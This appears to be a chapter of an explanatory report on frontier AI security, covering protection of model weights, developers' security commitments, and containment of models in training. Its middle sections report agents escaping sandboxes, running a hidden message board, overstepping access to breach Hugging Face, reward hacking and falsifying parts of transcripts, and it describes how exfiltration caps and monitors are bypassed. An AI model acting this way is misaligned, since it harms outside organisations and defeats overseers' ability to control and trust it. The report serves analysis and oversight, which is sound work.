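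A developer can also reduce the number of copies of the weights and the ways to access them. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a few central, closely monitored systems. Researchers then use the model through a limited interface that returns answers or experimental results and has no command for copying the weights. Most uses of a model don't need free access to the full weights, so this hinders researchers less than one might expect. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

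Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk or moving between machines. But a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and anyone who controls the machine could read them at that moment. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the chip that even the machine's operating system can't read. To get the decryption key, the chip must first send a signed record of the software it is running to a separate server, which checks that the developer has approved that software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't yet ready for production. It also requires the developer to trust the chip's manufacturer.

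Monitoring is meant to detect attacks that get past these barriers. Automated systems compare activity with its normal pattern and raise an alarm when, for example, an account suddenly reads far more data than its owner's job requires. Attackers can choose a time when few staff are working, such as a holiday night, so someone has to be on duty at all hours to respond.

#### Limiting outgoing data

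Model weights are unusually large for a secret, so a developer can slow their theft by capping outgoing network traffic. If a model's weights fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, a thief can copy them out in about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. With outgoing traffic capped at 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes a little over 9 days. If an alarm sounds when the transfer starts and the security team stops it an hour later, the thief has less than half a percent of the file with the cap, and all of it without.

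Customers who only exchange text with a model might hardly notice such a cap, because 10 megabits a second carries roughly 300,000 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. Images, video and research data need much more bandwidth, and a service with hundreds of millions of users would need many such connections. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

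There is plenty that the limit doesn't stop:

- A thief with 100 separate routes out, each with its own cap, needs only a little over two hours. The cap has to cover the total.
- Storing each weight less precisely can shrink the file to a quarter of its size, at some cost in quality. The theft then takes just over two days.
- A patient thief can send small amounts for months and stay below the level that triggers an alarm.
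- An administrator may be able to raise the cap, which is why RAND wants hardware to enforce it at SL4.
- Somebody can carry a storage device out of the building.
- Some valuable secrets are tiny. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. It lists 44 ways to steal them.

Distillation also gets round the limit, because a competitor can collect a model's answers as a paying customer.

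### What the developers have promised

The main developers set out their security commitments in safety policies that they published or revised in 2025. The policies differ most in which attackers the developers claim to stop.

Anthropic's security standard is the most detailed. The company activated its ASL-3 standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. It described more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people and limits on outgoing data. The standard targets criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, among others. It excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic, as well as a small number of other groups with state-level resources.

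About a week before activating its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees with access to systems that process the weights. The company presented this as a minor clarification, which is hard to accept because these employees are the ones best placed to steal a model. ASL-3 therefore covers less than RAND's SL3, which explicitly includes insiders, although some of Anthropic's controls would still make theft by insiders harder.

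| Developer | What its 2025 policy promised for dangerous models | Attackers it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The ASL-3 standard | States that target the company, and insiders with access to systems that process weights |
| Google DeepMind | Security in line with RAND's levels, from SL2 for early cyber and weapons thresholds to SL4 for models that could automate AI research | At SL2, insiders and crime syndicates. Google called the levels recommendations for the whole industry |
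| Microsoft | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for high-risk models | States, at that level |
| OpenAI | A list of controls on access, software development and monitoring | It named no class of attacker |
| Meta | Restricted access and protection against theft, as far as feasible and commercially practicable | It named no class of attacker |
| xAI | Protection against motivated attackers other than states | States |

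If a security policy doesn't say which attackers it is meant to stop, it is hard to show that the company has broken it, because after a theft the company can always say that the thief was unusually skilled. xAI's short promise is better than OpenAI's longer list in this respect because it names an attacker.

A company's promises are also weak evidence of what it does. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept a set of eight commitments, which most of the companies had signed in 2023. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers scored every company independently, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion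 with their colleagues.

Companies averaged 53% overall but 17% on weight security, the lowest-scoring commitment. (The results section gives 22.9% for weight security, but the individual scores only fit the lower figure.) Weight security had three indicators: cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of them, and 11 companies met none. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider threat programme. OpenAI did not get the point for that indicator, although it had the highest overall score, 83%.

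A zero in this study means that a company published no adequate evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. Some of the 11 companies mostly don't develop models, and Meta published the weights of its flagship models. The study therefore measures disclosure much better than security. RAND suggested in its 2026 report on algorithmic insights that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower security levels. This is an informed guess, and it doesn't cover the levels meant to stop attacks by states.

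### What thieves have taken so far

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. However, weights have leaked after developers shared them. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody posted it online within about a week. In early 2024 Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

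In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times reported the breach more than a year later. OpenAI had told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account from 2022 to 2023 while working with technology companies in China. A US jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. According to prosecutors, he initially evaded detection by pasting the material into a notes application on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDF files. A limit on outgoing data meant to stop terabyte-sized transfers wouldn't have caught him.

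The lack of a known theft of model weights is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of top state operations. William Saunders testified that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could once have taken GPT-4, which suggests that employees' honesty may have protected the model more than the company's security did.

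### A comparison: the US review of Microsoft

A review of a different kind of theft shows what outside investigators can find when a company gives them access. In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China used a Microsoft signing key they had obtained to read the email of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The key, a small piece of secret data, let them forge proof of identity for the company's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, investigated and published its report in April 2024.

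The board couldn't compel anyone to testify, but Microsoft cooperated. The board took evidence from 20 organisations, including victims, security researchers and Microsoft's competitors, so it could compare Microsoft's practices with those of other cloud companies. A board committee at a single company can rarely do this.

The board found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021, but had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage and had no automatic alternative. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using detailed activity logs for which it paid extra. By then the hackers had been reading some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft published a theory of how the hackers got the key, then took months to correct it after finding no evidence for it. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's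 security culture was inadequate.

The report recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan, with dates, for security reforms, and that the company consider postponing new features until it had made substantial improvements. It also said all cloud providers should give customers adequate logs at no extra charge. Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. It expanded a security programme it had begun in 2023, told employees to put security ahead of new features, and tied part of its executives' pay to the results. It is harder to tell from outside how much these changes improved its security.

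A frontier developer has the same weakness that the hackers exploited at Microsoft. If an intruder gets a small key to the system holding the weights, the number of protections elsewhere matters much less. A slow connection helps only if someone notices the theft in time, so the six weeks are also worth comparing with the nine days in the example above.

OpenAI's September 2024 update contained no findings of this kind. The government has since stopped such reviews, at least for now. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

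### Cost, speed and secrecy

Developers know how to reach the lower levels, and the measures in them are mostly good practice for any technology company. The measures in SL4 and SL5, however, slow research down. Researchers make progress by sharing code, reading each other's results and trying things quickly, and divided networks, second approvals and supervised access delay all of this. A company that accepts the delay may fall behind competitors that don't. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that reduce productivity the most.

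RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Some of the changes could take years because they affect how a company builds its data centres. A model that serves customers is particularly hard to protect because it has to receive questions and send answers over the internet.

Several groups have since been working on this. In *Security*, a 2025 conference talk, Thiergart described a task force of about 40 people that aimed to make Security Level 5 (SL5) an option for US developers within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* later reported more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers. Members published the first revision of a standard in May 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues,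 *SL5 Standard for AI Security*).

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for serving customers securely. It divides a data centre into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. It uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for moving information between the parts. Plans for SL5 are now fairly concrete, but they are still far from being a working data centre.

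Lack of money is another obstacle. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that important defences against states remain underfunded and that governments should pay for some of the research. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, has proposed a national sprint towards SL5 (Nevo, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). Public funding is reasonable because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people with no stake in the company. But even a well-funded company may fail to stop a determined state, which can spend years on one target and use methods unknown to defenders.

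Outsiders can't easily tell how far any company has got in securing its model weights. Some secrecy is necessary, and RAND's SL4 measures include restricting information about how the company protects its weights, but secrecy also hides neglect. Wang and colleagues note that at least one company had published evidence for each of the three weight-security indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much risk.

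An auditor who examines the more sensitive details in confidence needs a standard to check them against, and until recently none existed for this purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats AI data centres as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held a July workshop with talks on RAND's SL3 standard, the task force's SL5 standard and a government framework for AI data centres. If customers, insurers or regulators adopt one of these, auditors could test whether a developer meets the standard it claims to meet, such as SL3.

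### Sharing information about threats

In 2024, OpenAI said it was evaluating an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) because a group that attacks one AI company will probably try the others. Banks and other industries already have such centres.

The US government took up the idea in July 2025 in its AI Action Plan, which called on the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director to establish an AI-ISAC, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Seven months later, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defence, described the centre as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* had meanwhile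 argued against building a new centre. As the information technology industry's existing centre, IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an existing centre could at least have started work sooner.

The companies have made more progress by themselves on distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to share information about attempts to copy their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, and the other two declined to comment. Cooperation is easier on distillation because it costs all of them money and reporting it embarrasses nobody. A company that reports a break-in has to admit that its defences failed, possibly to a rival competing for the same customers.

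Two newer schemes could help a developer's security team, although neither is mainly about the theft of weights. In July 2026 the White House set up a group in which AI developers and operators of essential services share information about software flaws that AI systems have found (The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). In August an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by the chip maker Nvidia, proposed an exchange called SAFE for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, SAFE focuses on failures by AI agents, including attacks that models carried out during testing.

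It is also unclear which part of the US government would run such a centre. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a report recommending that CISA lead the protection of models and data centres. But CISA wasn't part of the AI task force that the White House promoted that autumn. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026), experts said that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

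## Containing models during training and testing

Data caps, second approvals and insider threat programmes protect a model from people. Containment, by contrast, protects other systems from the model.

Models often pose the most risk before release. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Developers also switch off some safeguards when they test for dangerous skills, because a model that refuses every hacking request would score badly however capable it was.

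Even good protection of a model's weights doesn't contain the model. A cap on outgoing data makes the weights harder to steal, but it hardly affects an agent that needs to send only a few lines of text to break into another company's server. OpenAI's 2024 recommendations didn't cover containment, and two years later the company's most public safety failure was a failure of containment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

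In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the tests involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which took most of the actions described below. The research model was a prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that stop its products from carrying out dangerous cyber tasks.

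Each agent, meaning one copy of a model working on one task, had its own sandbox with no direct internet access. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but they could all reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. Some found ways to exchange messages through it and to get onto the internet. Agents had been doing this since May, and OpenAI's staff saw signs of it several times.

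| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, they left each other notes on the shared service, and some reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | During an ExploitGym evaluation, they gained administrator control of the service | Staff followed up an alert, found the message board and advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
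| 4–7 July | Their heavy traffic made the service crash | Staff discovered the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | They got back onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | | After Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected |
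| 19–21 July | They broke further into OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alert | Staff began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July |

The agents ran code in Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious while it worked out what it could do.

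Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. This criticism is fair for June, when staff found agents using a message board that should not have existed and let the evaluation continue. It is a little harsh on the staff who responded on 5 July, since they took the service offline that day and reported the flaw to its maker the next. But they fixed the flaw without addressing the agents' tendency to look for flaws. OpenAI admits that its incident response leaders did not grasp at the time how significant the communication between agents was.

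Some OpenAI employees knew in May that an agent had reached the internet without permission, but the company didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The alert that led to this discovery came from the separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

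### The independent investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

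OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 later took part in the attack. The agents divided up the work. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments.

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack, concluded that hundreds of agents attacked another company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

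The evidence for what the agents did is strong. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, a copy of the message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. There were some serious limits:

- The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.
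- Some records were incomplete, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.
- The investigators couldn't question the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away, or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.
- OpenAI chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.
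- The effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in, OpenAI's handling of it and its planned remedies were all out of scope.

They also acknowledged that a report like theirs could discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern influenced some of their drafting choices, but they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, though readers should keep it in mind when weighing their praise for OpenAI's openness.

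According to The Decoder, METR had called in July for a wider investigation into whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would fix the cause. METR thought the investigation might take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues didn't cover either question, so the public has only OpenAI's own answers.

### Why the agents left their sandboxes

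OpenAI's explanation starts with the 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved and some of which are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. This fits Saachi Jain's point that a persistent model may exceed its limits.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described the same problem in another model trained for long-running tasks. Employees using the model saw kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access to it. OpenAI published the paper on 20 July, the day it found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face.

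Training had also rewarded the wrong behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and got the reward. OpenAI says this behaviour, called reward hacking, occurs in all current frontier language models. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident. Attempts to probe systems that were out of bounds had also become more common in the run where OpenAI measured them.

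OpenAI nevertheless called the incident an outlier, caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The scale of the attack on Hugging Face may have been exceptional, but OpenAI's own findings make it hard to see agents going out of bounds as rare. OpenAI concedes that impossible tasks are difficult to avoid in large training runs, and it wants its models to be persistent. By late October it had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

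### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July, when it said its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also mentions reports of AI misbehaviour involving Google that followed the Hugging Face disclosure, but gives no details.

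OpenAI and Anthropic both gave models hacking tasks and failed to keep them away from real targets, but they made different mistakes in setting up the tests. Anthropic's misconfiguration was a human error, while OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws in the shared service before they could get out. OpenAI's July incident is therefore more worrying as a measure of what models can do, although Anthropic's is a more embarrassing lapse in basic care. Communication between agents isn't unique to OpenAI either, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

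OpenAI itself decided to let an evaluation continue after staff had found the message board. Better sandboxes across the industry wouldn't prevent that sort of mistake.

### What OpenAI changed

The technical report promised changes in four areas: isolation, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

OpenAI had relied too heavily on a few barriers that failed together. Once agents controlled the shared service, they could also bypass the network restrictions. OpenAI now runs untrusted code inside virtual machines, which isolate the code from the underlying computer, and adds independent network controls around the whole cluster. It has also cut frontier training off from the live internet and built an "offline world" of stored web pages so that models can still learn to browse.

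OpenAI has cut off the training of its most advanced models from the internet, but the physical separation isn't complete because staff still need some connections to run and monitor the experiments (Diario TI, *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, 2026). Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, said true separation would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the cost (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*).

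The monitoring changes aim to catch problems that get past the barriers. Automated systems examine the models' actions and any available reasoning, and OpenAI wants them to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring requires additional computing power, estimated at 20% of what the monitored models use. By November, OpenAI said it was monitoring all internal deployments in which models use tools.

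In June the staff on call didn't think they had a reason to stop the evaluation. The new 30-minute rule makes stopping the default, so they now need a reason to let an evaluation continue.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI tested its monitors on an attack it already understood. Even an earlier alert wouldn't have helped if staff had responded as they did in June.

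The plans for assigning responsibility clearly may therefore be as important as the technical ones. OpenAI said it would define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. In August it was still developing these rules. The company's Safety Advisory Group and the SSC have roles in reviewing the work, but the report doesn't specify which of them, if either, can order a halt.

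In September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These include tamper-proof records of what agents do, automatic pausing of dangerous runs, and manual checks of training tasks. The guidelines do not cover the use of models after training, inside or outside the company.

### The training pauses

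Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

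Another incident on 20 September showed how far the repairs had progressed. An internal research model was assigned to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool didn't help, it used a configuration error to get limited internet access and question a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing it soon afterwards. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff ended the run manually about two and a half hours later.

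That is much faster than in July, when agents had internet access for about 12 days before OpenAI cut it off. It is still slow compared with the 30 minutes OpenAI had set for serious alerts a month earlier. The task was also harmless, so a hacking test can't explain the model's behaviour.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, along with most internal use of them. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack copies of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape and reach the internet. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce this until 23 October. It will not resume training the model that escaped in September.

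Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

The pauses made a difference, since OpenAI found and repaired real weaknesses during the September one. But 11 days, while long enough to fix software, is probably too short to change how a model behaves. OpenAI also didn't need anyone outside the company to agree that it was ready to restart. METR and Redwood said on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

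### Whether better isolation is enough

Some people attribute these incidents mostly to bad engineering. OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials for a service that could reach the internet, left known flaws unpatched on some machines, and resumed testing too soon. A company can correct all of that without understanding why a model behaves as it does. Isolation also works the same way whether a model is confused, cheating or deliberately hostile, while nobody can yet prove that a model has learned to behave well. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that sandboxing is harder than the public thinks but still tractable.

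OpenAI's tests in September give this view some support. The agents escaped, but OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. If every escape takes a lot of effort and sets off an alarm, staff have time to intervene. The tests also found flaws before a model in training could use them.

Agents keep escaping despite OpenAI's fixes. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, and agents regained internet access within two days. It overhauled its systems in August, and a model escaped through a configuration error in September. Defenders have to close every gap, and models are getting better at finding them, so the strengthened systems may contain the current generation of models but not the next.

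A more basic problem is that isolation only suits training and testing. Customers buy agents that can use websites, email and company systems, and a sandbox that blocked access to all of these would make the agents useless. If training rewards a model for getting around obstacles, the model may keep doing so after release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, and no improvement to the training environment would have made it fit for release.

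There is some evidence that developers can change this behaviour. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. That result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI alone. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If it applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have done so, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

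Such instructions also restrain a model without necessarily removing the habits it learned in training. To remove those habits, developers have to stop rewarding cheating, which means finding the impossible tasks and loopholes among enormous numbers of training problems. A model punished for cheating might also learn to cheat less visibly, so OpenAI's guidelines recommend that the automated graders used in training not see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

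The case for changing a model's behaviour is stronger than the case for isolating it, at least for any model that a company means to release. But developers still need isolation from the start, because they can't tell whether they have trained a model well until after they have trained it. OpenAI now accepts both points, writing in November that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone and could not yet fully rely on alignment.

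It will be hard to decide when to relax the isolation. OpenAI says it will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but, as Engadget noted, it has not described those safeguards. Offline training is costly and competitors may not do it, so OpenAI will be under pressure to decide that its models are ready. Without published criteria, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it restored access because its models had become safer or because it had fallen behind.

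## Public transparency about safety work

Transparency can mean disclosing a fact, explaining the reasoning behind a decision, or letting outsiders check a claim, but only checking reliably catches a company that is mistaken or lying. For example, if OpenAI decided to let models in training use the internet again, it could announce the change, say which safeguards had persuaded it, or give outsiders the test results and let them run their own tests to check whether the safeguards work.

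A company's explanation of a decision is still useful, because readers can spot a bad argument without access to the company's systems. A fact disclosed without an explanation is less useful, though it can prompt journalists and regulators to ask for one.

### What developers publish

A system card describes one model at the time of its release. OpenAI said in 2024 that its cards for GPT-4o and o1-preview covered attempts by outsiders to make the models misbehave, tests for the most serious risks, and the safeguards it had added. Such test results can expose weaknesses. For example, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour. This is a problem because OpenAI's monitors partly rely on reading that reasoning.

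System cards often leave out the details an outsider would need to repeat the tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often said little about their methods, and that none adequately disclosed how far a model's training data overlapped with the tests. Scores are hard to interpret without this information, because a model may do well on a test if it has already seen the answers.

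A risk report argues for a conclusion about how dangerous a company's models are. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, including those its staff use internally. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, and METR reviewed the reasoning. Readers can look for the weakest step in such an argument, which they can't do with a list of test results. But they mostly have to trust the company's evidence for each step, and the company chooses which risks to discuss.

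A safety framework sets out the rules a company promises to follow for all its models. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and includes a section on detecting, investigating and reporting serious incidents. A framework doesn't show whether staff follow it. About two days before OpenAI published this one, an internal team had noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission, and the public did not learn of this for months.

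OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accompanied the technical report on the July attack. Together they cover what the models did, why the barriers failed and what the company would change. Wijk and colleagues also investigated the agents' behaviour, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI alone.

Incident reports leave out anything a company hasn't noticed or has decided not to publish, so nobody can use them to estimate how often incidents happen. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that reviewed what companies had disclosed by 2026, found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

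### Measuring transparency

Two groups regularly score AI companies on what they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, covers only disclosure. Its 100 indicators range from the data and computing power used to build a model, through its capabilities and risks, to how people use it. For each indicator, the researchers decide whether a company has disclosed enough to earn a point.

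The AI Safety Index covers companies' safety practices in six areas, including information sharing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, produces the index. Seven experts grade the companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator.

| | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
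|---|---|---|
| Latest edition | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Coverage | 13 companies, 100 indicators | 9 companies, 37 indicators |
| Evidence | Reports by 7 companies. The researchers compiled the other 6 | Public documents up to 3 June 2026, and survey answers from 5 companies |
| Highest | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |
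| Other results | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, C. Meta, D+ |
| Change | The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 | Since winter 2025, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F. Meta rose from D to D+ |

The transparency index fell partly because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators in 2025 and scored some secretive companies for the first time. The rise in 2024 was also partly due to a change in method, because the researchers had begun asking companies for reports, and many companies used them to disclose new information. Still, most companies that appeared in both of the last two editions scored lower in the later one. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. Some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

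A company's transparency score in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) depends heavily on how much effort it puts into helping the researchers. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. OpenAI submitted a report and Anthropic didn't, yet Anthropic had disclosed enough to satisfy nearly every indicator that OpenAI satisfied. The exceptions were rewards for reporting flaws in its AI and its policy on keeping and deleting data.

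One objection to both indexes is that they score paperwork, so a company could get high marks for documents that its engineers ignore. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) partly supports the objection, because eight of the nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than they did overall. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for its preparations against existential risk.

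Outsiders who can't enter a company have to start with its documents, and if it publishes none, they have no way to catch it breaking its word. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that xAI shared no information about its model's risks or how it reduces them. Treating that silence as neutral would be strange. The institute's experts also look beyond documents, to evidence such as benchmark results and each company's record of causing harm. They concluded that companies' stated commitments were not a reliable guide to what they do.

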